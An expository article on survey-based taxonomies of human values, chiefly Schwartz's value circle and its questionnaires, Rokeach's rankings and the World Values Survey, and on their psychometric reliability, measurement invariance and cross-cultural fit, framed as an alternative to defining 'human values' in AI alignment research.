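# Survey-based value taxonomies as an alternative to defining human values

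## Mapping values instead of defining them

A value taxonomy is an ordered list or map of the kinds of things people value. Psychologists and political scientists have drawn up many of them since the 1930s, from theory, survey answers, or both. The two best known are the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's circle of ten basic values and a two-dimensional chart of countries by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. The chart is based on the World Values Survey, an international programme of opinion surveys. Both taxonomies began as tools for comparing people and societies. AI researchers now use them too, because they have no agreed definition of the "human values" they want AI systems to respect.

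For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 research papers from 2016 to 2024 on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated values as measurable. 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, typically a rater's choice between two answers from a model, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. The 82% may overstate how often the field as a whole uses this proxy, because Smart and colleagues collected their sample by following citations to four well-known papers, at least three of which concern training on human preferences or feedback. The lack of definitions is harder to attribute to the sample, because the annotators excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

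Other reviews of the field describe the same problem. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), the hundreds of existing AI guidelines too often describe values in vague language, and researchers do not agree on what "value alignment" means. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes "human values" as an extremely broad and underspecified target. Writing a definition is one way to fix what the term covers, but there are others, and people use many words competently without being able to define them.

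### Conditions, typical cases and positions

To define what it means to value security, philosophers have traditionally asked for necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning a rule that fits every case of valuing security and nothing else. A first attempt might say that a person values security if and only if she wants to be free from physical danger, but this excludes the man who stays in a dull job for the pension. Widening the rule to freedom from loss of any kind wrongly includes the collector who cannot bear to part with a stamp. Each repair tends to invite another counterexample. When such a rule does succeed, though, it is very useful because it settles every new case in advance.

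People can also start from clear examples of security, such as a locked door, savings against illness or a country at peace, and count a new case as security to the degree that it resembles them. A tidy kitchen would be a doubtful case. This approach needs no sharp boundary, but two people who start from different examples will end up with somewhat different concepts. Smart and colleagues come close to this approach when they compare values with emotions as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett understands them, as a category whose instances vary widely with their cultural circumstances. However, they emphasize the variety and propose no typical core.

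A map of values explains a word like "security" by its relations to other value words. Schwartz's circle puts security between power on one side and conformity and tradition on the other, and opposite self-direction and stimulation. This placement predicts that people who give security high priority will also tend to care about conformity, and care less about thinking and acting independently. Researchers can check this against survey answers without first deciding whether wanting a tidy kitchen counts as valuing security. But the placement doesn't determine what counts as security, which matters if the map is meant to replace a definition.

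Working taxonomies mix these approaches. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) defines the central goal of security as the safety, harmony and stability of society, of relationships and of the self. He also lists family security, national security, social order, cleanliness and the returning of favours as specific values that represent security, and gives security a place on the circle of values. He includes a specific value if acting on it promotes the central goal, so cleanliness counts even though few people would name it as a typical example of security.

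### Rokeach's ranking of 36 values

Psychologists were listing values and asking people about them before Schwartz. In *Psychology and Value*, Steinert (2023) traces the first psychological theory of values to Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport, who in 1931 distinguished six types of value orientation, including the theoretical, the economic and the religious. Schwartz's more direct predecessor was the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach, who in 1973 defined values as lasting beliefs that one way of behaving, or one end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. Rokeach drew up a list of 18 values for each half of this definition. Terminal values are desirable end states, such as self-respect, pleasure, family security and national security. Instrumental values are ways of behaving that help people reach those end states, such as politeness and courage.

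In Rokeach's survey, respondents rank the values in each list from most to least important as guiding principles in their own lives. He held that everyone has the same 36 values and that people differ only in how they rank them. He thought this ranking was a large part of what makes people who they are.

Thirty-six ranks are awkward to work with, so psychologists looked for a few broader dimensions. They usually used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many answers. N. T. Feather and E. R. Peay tried to reduce the lists this way in 1975, as did Charles Johnston in 1995, but these and other attempts have not produced one consistent set of factors. The ranking format may be part of the reason. The ranks from 1 to 18 always add up to 171, so a respondent who moves one value up must move at least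 one other down. This alone makes the average correlation among the 18 values in each list slightly negative (about −0.06 if all of them vary equally), whether or not the values conflict in anyone's life. The effect is small, so it can hardly be the whole explanation.

Critics also objected to Rokeach's lists of values. He had started from several hundred, which he took from the literature and from suggestions by 130 people, and Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker argued in 1993 that his criteria for cutting them down were inadequate. They also doubted that respondents who rank the same word mean the same thing by it. Schwartz objects that no theory guided the selection and that it left out tradition and power, which he regards as critical. A theory could also help show which values belong together. Rokeach lists "family security" and "national security" as two of 18 entries without indicating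 whether they are related, while Schwartz treats both as expressions of one goal and then checks whether answers about them correlate.

### What the two maps define and what they leave open

Schwartz does define values. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz spells this out elsewhere in six features. Values differ from attitudes chiefly in that they hold across situations. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among strangers, whereas an attitude concerns a particular object, such as a tax or a political party. Schwartz's wording has changed slightly. Steinert quotes a 1994 version in which values are goals and a 1999 version in which they are conceptions of the desirable, but in both, values guide choice.

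The definition covers what it is for someone to hold a value, and leaves open which values are right. Steinert distinguishes "value", a quality that an object has or that people attribute to it, from "values", the goals and ideals that people consider important. Schwartz studies values in the second sense. His circle includes power because people pursue it, and a high score for power is neither praise nor blame. Smart and colleagues call the theory ultimately monistic, meaning that it reduces all value to one kind, because it resolves conflicts between values through a hierarchy of importance. That seems too strong, since the hierarchy is one person's order of priorities, Schwartz allows ties in it, and a person can rank ten goals without believing that they are all versions of a single good.

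The World Values Survey has no comparable definition behind it. It collects answers on religion, family, work, politics and other topics, mostly attitudes towards particular things, and researchers then look for broader orientations in the results. Schwartz says this is common in survey research, where values are thought of as deep, abstract motivations but measured with attitude questions. He considers it risky to infer values from attitudes, because several different values may explain the same answer. A respondent who picks the protection of free speech as the country's most important goal probably values openness and tolerance, but he might instead belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control. Schwartz wrote this while recommending his own questionnaire to the European Social Survey, so he had an interest in the comparison, but the example is still sound. *Theory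 and Method* (2002) also criticises Inglehart's concepts and scales of values, and proposes separating universal values from people's concrete value orientations.

A country's position on the chart summarises how its people answered the survey. Like the circle, the survey provides no basis for deciding which values are right, so it doesn't rank one corner of the chart above another.

### Items, scales and underlying dimensions

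How far a map of values can be trusted depends on the scores used to build it, and psychologists have standard terms for judging those scores. An item is a single question or statement. In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), each item briefly describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to live in secure surroundings, and respondents choose one of six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". A scale is a set of items whose answers researchers combine into one score. The security scale in the 21-item PVQ has two items. The underlying dimension is what the scale is meant to measure, in this case how strongly a person actually values security. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the answers.

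Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when researchers repeat it or swap its items for equivalent ones. Schwartz reports two studies in which students filled in the PVQ twice. For security, the correlation between the two occasions was .88 in Israel, after two weeks, and .70 in Germany, after six. A different check needs only one sitting and looks at whether the items within a scale agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

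α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r the average correlation between them. With r at .3, two items give an alpha of .46 and four items give .63, so short scales tend to score badly. In the Israeli student data alpha was .64 for security and only .37 for tradition. Schwartz's defence is that he chose the items to cover different sides of each value, and that items which merely repeated one another would raise the figure without measuring more. This is a fair point about breadth. It does not make an individual's score on a two-item scale any less noisy.

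Human judges need the same check. Smart and colleagues had two annotators read each paper, and the annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value. Two people who each answered "no" to a random 79% of the papers would agree on about 67% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.22. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but agreement on the fifteen questions in their table averages about 70%. Even the finding that most alignment papers lack a definition of value therefore depends on a judgement about which careful readers disagree.

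Validity is how far a measurement captures what researchers claim it captures. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. One kind of evidence for validity is agreement with another instrument. Security scores from the PVQ correlated .67 with security scores from Schwartz's older questionnaire, and neither correlated as strongly with any other value on the other questionnaire. But both questionnaires come from the same theory and rely on self-reports, so they could agree and still share the same blind spots. It helps more to compare scores with something other than another values questionnaire, such as party support. Schwartz expected that among Israeli students, supporters of nationalist parties would score highest on security and liberals lowest. The averages were 4.63 for nationalists, 4.19 for the centre and 3.72 for liberals. The groups were small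 (30, 100 and 47 students), but the differences were statistically significant.

Validity is also a problem for Inglehart's four-item index, because its scores depend at least partly on the state of the economy. The index sorts people into materialists, who put economic and physical security first, and postmaterialists, who put freedom and self-expression first. One of the materialist options is "fighting rising prices". Schwartz cites an experiment in which Harold Clarke and colleagues replaced it with "creating more jobs". The new wording produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the old wording produced more when inflation was high.

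### When equal scores mean different things

Comparing groups requires one thing more, measurement invariance: the questionnaire has to work in the same way in every group. Researchers commonly model an answer as

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the underlying value + error

The loading is how many points the answer rises when the value is one unit stronger. The intercept is the expected answer from someone at zero on the underlying dimension. *Measurement Invariance* describes the standard test, in which researchers fit the model to all the groups together, then require more and more of its parameters to be equal across groups, checking each time whether the model still fits the data.

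| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Structure: the same items belong to the same dimensions | The general pattern of dimensions, but no scores |
| Metric | Structure and loadings | How a value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Structure, loadings and intercepts | Average scores |

Two hypothetical countries, Orsia and Velland, both average 4 on a six-point item about living in secure surroundings. In both, each one-unit increase in how strongly people value security adds one point to their answer, so the loadings match. But Orsians find it embarrassing to admit to fear and Vellanders do not, so someone who does not value security at all answers 1 in Orsia and 2 in Velland. The Orsian average is therefore 1 + 3 and the Velland average is 2 + 2, so Orsians value security at strength 3 and Vellanders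 at strength 2, despite their equal averages. Researchers could still ask whether age makes more difference to how strongly people value security in one country than in the other, because one point represents the same difference in strength in both.

Now suppose the intercept is 1 in both countries, but Vellanders reserve strong words for grave matters, so each unit of strength adds only half a point to their answers. An average answer of 3 then means strength 2 in Orsia and strength 4 in Velland. Comparisons of age gaps fail too, since a half-point difference between young and old is half a unit in Orsia and a whole unit in Velland. Worse, Vellanders might treat cleanliness as a religious duty, so their answers about it move with the tradition items and not with the other security items. The two countries would then have different structures, and a "security" score would be a different mixture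 in each.

Researchers can correct some of these problems. If Vellanders add a point to every answer, subtracting each person's average over all items from each of their answers removes it. Psychologists call the result a centred score, and Schwartz recommends either this or an equivalent statistical correction. But if Vellanders add the point to only one security item, subtracting the average of 21 items removes only a twenty-first of it.

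Real surveys have the same problem. *Measurement Invariance* lists published failures for both traditions, including a study co-authored by Schwartz which found that researchers cannot validly compare average value scores across all countries in the European Social Survey. Some methodologists accept a weaker standard, partial invariance, under which at least two items per dimension must have equal loadings and intercepts and the rest may differ. This helps very little with the 21-item PVQ, because nine of its ten values have only two items each, and for those values partial invariance is the same as full invariance.

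## How the Schwartz value circle is built

Schwartz worked out a theory of values and then wrote questionnaires to measure the values in it. The theory starts from six features, which Schwartz finds implicit in the work of many earlier writers:

1. Values are beliefs tied to emotion. People who value independence become agitated when something threatens it, and despair when they cannot protect it.
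2. Values refer to desirable goals, such as fairness or social equality.
3. Values hold across situations, unlike norms and attitudes.
4. Values serve as standards by which people judge actions, policies, events and one another.
5. Each person orders values by their importance relative to one another.
6. The relative importance of all the values that bear on an action guides that action.

In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. A woman who cares a lot about tradition may therefore still stay at home if pleasure and independence matter more to her. *Basic Human Values* lists only the first five features, but the circle depends on the sixth, because the circle is a claim about which values people can serve with the same action. People seldom make such trade-offs deliberately.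 Schwartz thinks they rarely notice how their values influence everyday decisions until two values they cherish conflict.

All values share these features, so Schwartz distinguishes them by the goal each one expresses. He derives the goals from three requirements that all people must meet: their needs as biological organisms, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity comes from the last two, because people can't deal with one another smoothly, or keep a group together, unless they restrain impulses that might hurt others. Self-direction comes from the biological need for mastery and the need for some autonomy in dealing with other people.

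Schwartz's ten values follow only loosely from these requirements, which are broad enough to support many other lists and don't settle whether pleasure and excitement are two values or one. He also drew on earlier theories, questionnaires from different cultures, and religious and philosophical writing. He kept tradition separate from conformity because of empirical findings. To look for gaps in the list, researchers in 18 countries added values they thought it lacked. Schwartz's team assigned each addition in advance to one of the ten values, and the additions then correlated with the existing items as expected, so no eleventh value emerged. He accepts that no test can prove the list complete.

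### Ten goals in a circle

The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle, with the last row next to the first.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently: choosing, creating, exploring | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
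| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of actions that might upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
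| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

"Conservation" here means keeping things as they are. The protection of nature belongs to universalism.

Neighbouring values share part of their goal. Achievement and power both aim at social esteem, but people pursue achievement by performing well in a concrete task and power by holding a dominant position. Benevolence and universalism both concern the welfare of others but differ in which others they cover. Conformity and tradition both put what others expect ahead of one's own wishes. Conformity means deferring to people one meets often, such as parents, teachers or bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to customs and ideas from the past. These two are so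 close that Schwartz puts them in a single wedge, with tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the values on the opposite side of the circle.

In Schwartz's theory, two values conflict when actions that serve one tend to obstruct the other. Defying an authority, for example, goes against conformity but serves both self-direction and stimulation. Achievement tends to conflict with benevolence because someone who spends the evening improving his own sales figures is not helping a colleague who has fallen behind. The same work may well increase his power in the company, so achievement and power tend to be compatible. Schwartz adds that people do pursue opposing values, through different actions and at different times. A single action can also serve both achievement and benevolence, as when a surgeon saves a difficult patient. Such cases are consistent with the theory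 as long as they are less common than those in which serving one value obstructs the other.

These conflicts produce two broad oppositions, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Schwartz gives two further reasons for arranging the values this way. First, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction mainly concern a person's own interests, while the other five mainly concern relations with other people. Second, power, security, conformity and tradition help people cope with anxiety by controlling threats, keeping the current order or avoiding conflict, while the values on the other side of the circle express growth and are relatively free of anxiety. Achievement belongs to both sides because success can relieve worry about one's competence or simply confirm that competence.

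### The questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), the older of Schwartz's instruments, lists 56 or 57 abstract values, depending on the version, each with a short explanation in brackets. Respondents first pick out the values that matter most and least to them. They then use those as anchors to rate the rest as guiding principles in their lives, from 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance), or −1 for a value they oppose. The ten scores use only the 46 items that have nearly the same meaning in different cultures.

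The SVS assumes that people have already put their values into abstract words and can report them. Respondents with little schooling found this difficult, so Schwartz wrote the PVQ, which uses portraits of people that do not mention values. One portrait describes a woman who likes to come up with new ideas and do things in an original way, and respondents who find her very similar to themselves score high on self-direction. Schwartz's team simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. Respondents say how much the person is like them. If they had to say how much they are like the person, they might think of many traits of their own that the portrait leaves out and overlook the shared value.

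The PVQ has three main versions. Schwartz wrote the 21-item version for the European Social Survey, with two items for each value except universalism, which he considers the most complex value and which has three. A 40-item version covers the same ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) introduced a 57-item version that also measures 19 narrower values. Its revised form is now called the PVQ-RR. The figures below come from *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021).

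| | SVS | 21-item PVQ | 40-item PVQ | 57-item PVQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of each item | Abstract term with explanation | Two sentences | Two sentences | One sentence |
| Minutes to complete, for 90% of respondents | 10–20 | 2–5 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Average alpha of the ten values | .61 | .57 | .64 | .77 |
| Average alpha of the 19 values | – | – | – | .72 |

The change to single sentences removes an ambiguity. One of the older achievement portraits describes a woman who wants to be very successful and likes to impress people, so a respondent who wants success but hates showing off has no good answer. The 57-item version is also more reliable, though mostly because it is longer. An alpha of .57 from two items implies an average correlation between items of about .40, and five items with the same average correlation would have an alpha of .77. The 19 narrower scales have three items each,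 and their average alpha of .72 implies a correlation of about .46, so the narrower definitions seem to have made the items somewhat more alike.

Comparing raw scores across studies requires care because the numbering of the answers varies. The 2012 paper numbers the answers of the original PVQ from 1 to 6, while Schwartz's 2021 comparison gives a scale from 0 to 6 for all three versions.

### Centring: two people with the same priorities

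Suppose that Marta and Jonas each rate four portraits on the six-point scale. Marta likes to agree with things and Jonas does not.

| | Benevolence | Security | Stimulation | Power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's ratings | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Jonas's ratings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Centred scores, for both | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Judged by their raw ratings, Marta cares as much about power as Jonas does about security, even though she rated power lowest. Their centred scores are identical, with benevolence first and power last. Schwartz also defends this correction on theoretical grounds, arguing that if trade-offs between values guide behaviour, the scores should measure each value's importance relative to the person's other values.

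Researchers sometimes add the overall average of the sample back to the centred scores, so that the results look like ordinary ratings. Schwartz and colleagues did this with ratings on a six-point scale, where the overall average was 4.26. Caring for close others scored 5.41, which is 1.15 above the average, and power over resources scored 3.05, which is 1.21 below it.

Centring also discards information. Jonas may give lower ratings than Marta because he cares less about everything on the list, not because he is reluctant to agree, and his centred scores would be the same either way. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, suggest that a person's average rating partly reflects how far values guide that person's life in general. To test this, they compared the average ratings of 54,673 respondents to the European Social Survey with their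 answers about optimism, health and a sense of direction in life. They concluded that the average can be meaningful in itself.

Centring also lowers the correlations between values, as Rokeach's ranking does, because centred scores always add up to zero. For ten value scores that vary equally, the average correlation has to be −1/9, or about −.11. Correlations with other variables change too. Borg and Bardi discuss Parks-LeDuc and colleagues' meta-analysis of 60 studies, in which power correlated −.57 with agreeableness, a personality trait, when researchers had centred the ratings and −.25 when they had not. No study used both methods, so some of the difference may come from the samples. The centred figure also measures something different, namely how agreeableness relates to how much people care about power compared with their other values.

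### From correlations to points on a map

Value researchers plot survey answers using multidimensional scaling, a method that uses the distances between points to show how strongly variables are related. They first correlate every pair of items across all respondents, which gives 210 correlations for 21 items. A positive correlation means that people who rate one item highly tend to rate the other highly too.

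The correlations then have to become distances, with the highest correlations giving the shortest distances. One simple rule is distance = 1 − r. Suppose that stimulation correlates .5 with hedonism and −.4 with conformity, and hedonism correlates −.2 with conformity. The distances are 0.5, 1.4 and 1.2, and anyone with a ruler and compasses can draw that triangle. A fourth value is harder, because it has to be at the right distance from all three corners at once, and a flat sheet of paper may have no such place. For 21 items, a computer program tries to match 210 distances by choosing just 42 coordinates, so it looks for the arrangement with the least error. The usual measure of error is called stress:

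stress = √( Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd² )

Here d is the distance between two points on the map, d̂ is the distance implied by their correlation, and Σ is the sum over all pairs. A stress of 0 is a perfect fit. Value researchers typically use a form of the method in which only the order of the distances has to match the order of the correlations, which makes a good fit easier to reach.

The program starts from an initial arrangement of the points and moves them until the stress stops falling. Schwartz and colleagues started from the predicted circle. This could favour the theory, because such programs sometimes settle on an arrangement near the starting point when a better one exists. Schwartz and colleagues report very similar results when they used a standard alternative, calculating the starting positions from the data. Only the distances between points matter, so researchers may turn or flip the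 finished map, and published circles therefore face different ways.

The program produces a scatter of points without borders. Researchers draw the borders and check whether the items written for each value fall into a separate region. Borders may bend, as long as no region includes items from another value. Schwartz and colleagues were more lenient with maps of single samples, where a value with three items counted as distinct if a line around those items enclosed at most one item from another value. Researchers have some room for judgement, because they can bend a border around an awkward point. The predicted order of the regions is harder to match by luck, because ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, ignoring starting point and direction.

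Borg and Bardi found that centred ratings produce a rounder circle with lower stress, but raw ratings also give an acceptable map. Schwartz and colleagues used raw ratings for their map.

The theory, however, concerns conflicts within one person, who cannot easily pursue both novelty and custom with the same action, while the correlations compare different people. Stimulation and tradition might correlate negatively just because young people favour stimulation and old people favour tradition, even if nobody felt torn between them. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* addresses this problem with an unfolding model, which places respondents on the same map as the values, with each person nearest to the values they rate highest.

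### Why the correlations should form a wave

If the values really form a circle, the correlation between any two of them should fall as the angle between them grows. A common way to write this is

r = a + b × cos(angle)

where a is the average level of the correlations and b is how strongly they depend on position. With a at .1 and b at .4, two values 36 degrees apart would correlate .42, two at right angles .10, and two on opposite sides −.30.

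The cosine follows from a simple model of how people answer. Suppose a person's score on a value at angle θ is

score = g + x cos θ + y sin θ + error

where g is the person's general tendency to give high ratings, and x and y are the person's positions on the two broad oppositions. If g, x and y are independent of one another and x and y vary equally, the covariance between values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is the variance of g plus the variance of x times cos(θ₁ − θ₂). With equal variances for all the values, dividing by that variance gives a and b. In this model a comes entirely from g, the component that centring is meant to remove.

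If a variable outside the circle correlates with g, x or y, its correlations with the ten values should follow the same pattern, rising to one peak and falling to one trough in order around the circle. Schwartz's own prediction is weaker because it doesn't specify the shape of the curve. He expects only that neighbouring values will have similar correlations with an outside variable, and that the correlations will fall steadily in both directions from the highest to the lowest.

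For example, the "observed" column gives the correlations Schwartz reports between age and each value in a representative sample of 5,867 Italians. The last column gives the best-fitting wave, assuming the values are spaced 36 degrees apart.

| Value | Observed correlation with age | Fitted wave |
|---|---|---|
| Security | .24 | .13 |
| Conformity | .23 | .27 |
| Tradition | .26 | .29 |
| Benevolence | .14 | .20 |
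| Universalism | .13 | .03 |
| Self-direction | −.16 | −.16 |
| Stimulation | −.29 | −.29 |
| Hedonism | −.35 | −.32 |
| Achievement | −.24 | −.23 |
| Power | −.07 | −.05 |

The wave accounts for about 94% of the variation among the ten correlations with age. It peaks between conformity and tradition, close to tradition, and is lowest near hedonism. The correlations for security and universalism are both about .10 higher than the wave would give. Spacing the values equally around the circle is a convenience, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that the real distances between neighbouring values may differ.

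Other variables fit less well. In South Africa, education correlated −.12 with power and −.18 with conformity, but .11 with security, which lies between them. Schwartz takes such deviations as a sign that several different motives influence the behaviour or attitude in question. He may well be right in a given case, but if every deviation can be explained this way, no single one can count against the circle. A fair test has to measure how often and how closely the pattern appears across many variables. Researchers used to judge this by eye or by arbitrary rules, so Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues developed an index of how closely a set of correlations follows a sine wave (*Detecting sinusoidal patterns from circumplex models of psychological constructs*). A more direct check uses the correlations among the values themselves. Hinz, Brähler and colleagues (2005) compared the theoretical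 distances around the circle with the answers of 1,896 Germans (*Investigating the Circumplex Structure of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ)*).

### From ten values to 19

Schwartz wrote in 1992 that the values form a continuum and that his division of it into ten was arbitrary. He and his colleagues later compared it to the circle of colours, where red shades into orange without a natural border. Most researchers nevertheless treated the ten values as separate things. The 2012 paper went back to the continuum and divided it more finely:

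| Original value | Values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thought: freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities. Action: freedom to decide what one does |
| Stimulation | Stimulation: excitement, novelty and change |
| Hedonism | Hedonism: pleasure |
| Achievement | Achievement: success by social standards |
| Power | Dominance: control over people. Resources: control over material and social resources |
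| New, between power and security | Face: protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation |
| Security | Personal: safety in one's immediate surroundings. Societal: safety and stability in the wider society |
| Tradition | Tradition: keeping up cultural, family or religious traditions |
| Conformity | Rules: obeying rules, laws and formal obligations. Interpersonal: not upsetting or harming others |
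| New, between conservation and self-transcendence | Humility: recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things |
| Benevolence | Dependability: being someone the in-group can rely on. Caring: devotion to the welfare of the in-group |
| Universalism | Concern: equality, justice and protection for all people. Nature: preserving the natural environment. Tolerance: accepting and understanding people unlike oneself |

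Schwartz and colleagues looked for distinct components in the definition of each value, then checked whether older data separated them, using scaling maps from 344 samples in 83 countries and four factor-analytic studies. Self-direction split cleanly into items about thought, which were closer to universalism, and items about action, which were closer to stimulation. Stimulation did not split, although its definition names excitement, novelty and challenge. Humility came from the questionnaire items instead of a definition. Schwartz had written several items for tradition about being modest and accepting one's lot, although the definition of tradition had never mentioned modesty, and these items kept separating from those about customs and religion.

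The finer division can show which part of a broad value matters. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, while personal security did not predict this opinion. A single security score would have hidden this difference and might have led readers to conclude that these respondents were worried about their own safety.

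The number of values is therefore partly a matter of convenience. Schwartz now says that researchers can divide the circle into as many or as few values as is useful, and a study of broad political differences may need only the four higher-order groups. Survey answers still limit how finely the circle can be divided, since a distinction that respondents do not make isn't useful. Not every value has a settled place on the circle, either. The SVS item about health was far from the security items in 45% of 255 samples, and Schwartz and colleagues suggest that health, which is not among the 19 values, may be a further value whose meaning varies between cultures.

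Moving the borders also changes what the old names cover. Researchers can combine the 19 values to recover the original ten, but Schwartz and colleagues found that face then fits best with security, and humility with conformity. The SVS counts preserving one's public image towards power and being humble towards tradition. Someone who cares a lot about reputation but little about money or authority would therefore score higher on power and lower on security in the SVS than with the recombined 2012 values.

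## How well the circle fits human answers

Psychologists who say the circle "fits" may mean that the values appear in the predicted order, that people's answers separate each value from its neighbours, that researchers can compare different groups' average scores, or that scores predict what people do. A questionnaire can do well on one of these and badly on another, and the evidence for the predicted order is much better than the evidence for comparing groups' averages.

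The largest test of the 57-item questionnaire covers the first three. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) analysed answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. They count cultural groups rather than countries because, for example, Jewish and Arab Israelis appear separately. Researchers in each place recruited their own samples, mostly convenience samples, and gave Schwartz their data in return for the questionnaire. The samples ranged from 226 people in Romania to 6,867 in the United States, and their average age from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that this variety makes the test harder, since a common structure is less likely to emerge from such different samples. They are right about the structure, but the variety is a problem for average scores because it mixes differences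 between countries with differences between students and older adults.

### The order around the circle

Schwartz and Cieciuch combined the correlations from all 49 groups, giving each group equal weight, and drew one scaling map. All 19 values appeared in the predicted order, though they were not equally spaced. Societal security lay a little too close to the centre because it correlated more positively with the universalism values than its position implies. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that societal security and universalism both express concern for the wider society.

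A pooled map can hide groups that don't fit it. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore rotated each group's own map until it matched the pooled one as closely as possible, and calculated Tucker's phi for each of the two dimensions:

phi = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x is a value's coordinate on the group's map, y is its coordinate on the pooled map, and a phi of 1 means the two sets of coordinates are proportional. The first dimension separates values about a person's own interests from values about relations with others, and all 49 groups scored above .90 on it. The second separates growth values (openness to change and self-transcendence) from self-protection values (conservation and self-enhancement). On this dimension, 40 groups scored above .90, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below .85, which Schwartz and Cieciuch treat as a clear mismatch.

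Phi is too lenient to establish the paper's conclusion that almost all the groups reproduce the circular order. If ten values were evenly spaced on a perfect circle and two neighbours swapped places, phi would still be at least .92 on both dimensions, so a group could pass with two values in the wrong order.

Cieciuch and Schwartz (2012), in *The number of distinct basic values and their structure assessed by PVQ-40*, found such a swap in the answers of 10,439 Poles. Benevolence and universalism had traded places, which put benevolence next to self-direction and universalism next to the conservation values. Researchers who use the circle usually accept deviations of this size. Bilsky and Janik (2008), in *The structural organization of human values*, count it as minor when two neighbouring values share one region, provided that both belong to the same higher-order group, as benevolence and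 universalism do. The leniency is reasonable here, because only 11 of the 181,440 possible orders of ten values are the predicted one or differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random order would come this close about once in 16,500 tries. But doing better than a random order is not hard, since someone who had never heard of Schwartz would probably guess that people who like excitement also like pleasure, and that people who respect custom tend to obey rules.

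Choices in the analysis also affect how well the answers appear to fit the circle. Peter Mohler and colleagues stated in 2006 that the German data in the European Social Survey showed "quite some deviations from the ideal value circle". Bilsky and Janik reanalysed those data together with two later rounds and found that all three German samples matched the theory perfectly. They started the scaling program from the predicted positions, and they cite a textbook's advice to prefer the solution closest to the hypothesis even if its stress is somewhat higher than another's. This is a sound way to test whether the answers are compatible with a circle, but it can't show that a circle describes them better than some other arrangement.

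Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, object that researchers judge scaling maps subjectively, and they cite evidence that the method is biased towards producing circles. Their test estimates an angle for each value, predicts every correlation from the angles, and measures how far the real correlations depart from the predictions. They sorted 318 tables of correlations, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries, into eight clusters with similar patterns, then applied the test. Only three clusters fitted well and roughly matched the predicted structure, so this stricter method finds the circle in far fewer places than scaling does. The clusters differ in size, so three out of eight isn't the share of people who fit the circle.

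The fit also depends on the questionnaire. Ronald Fischer took 53 samples of teachers who had answered the older Schwartz Value Survey and compared each sample's map with the pooled map. The average phi was only .525. The corresponding figure for ten values in the 57-item questionnaire is .953. Schwartz and Cieciuch take this as evidence that the new questionnaire is better, and it probably is. The difference also means that single-sample maps from the older survey deserve less confidence than researchers often gave them.

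Traces of the circle appear even in lists of values that Schwartz did not write. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) built scales for eight of Schwartz's ten values from Rokeach's items in a Dutch survey panel. They could not build scales for power and tradition, the two values Schwartz had criticised Rokeach for leaving out.

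### From a circle to an ellipse

The most systematic misfit is in the opposition between growth and self-protection. Johnny Fontaine and colleagues (2008) analysed the older survey's results from students and teachers in 38 countries and largely recovered the order of the ten values. However, more items were out of place in less developed countries, and this relation was very strong (a standardised coefficient of −.88). Growth and self-protection items had moved towards the centre, which squashed the circle into an ellipse. Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011) found the same in representative European samples, where the number of misplaced items correlated −.65 with a country's development.

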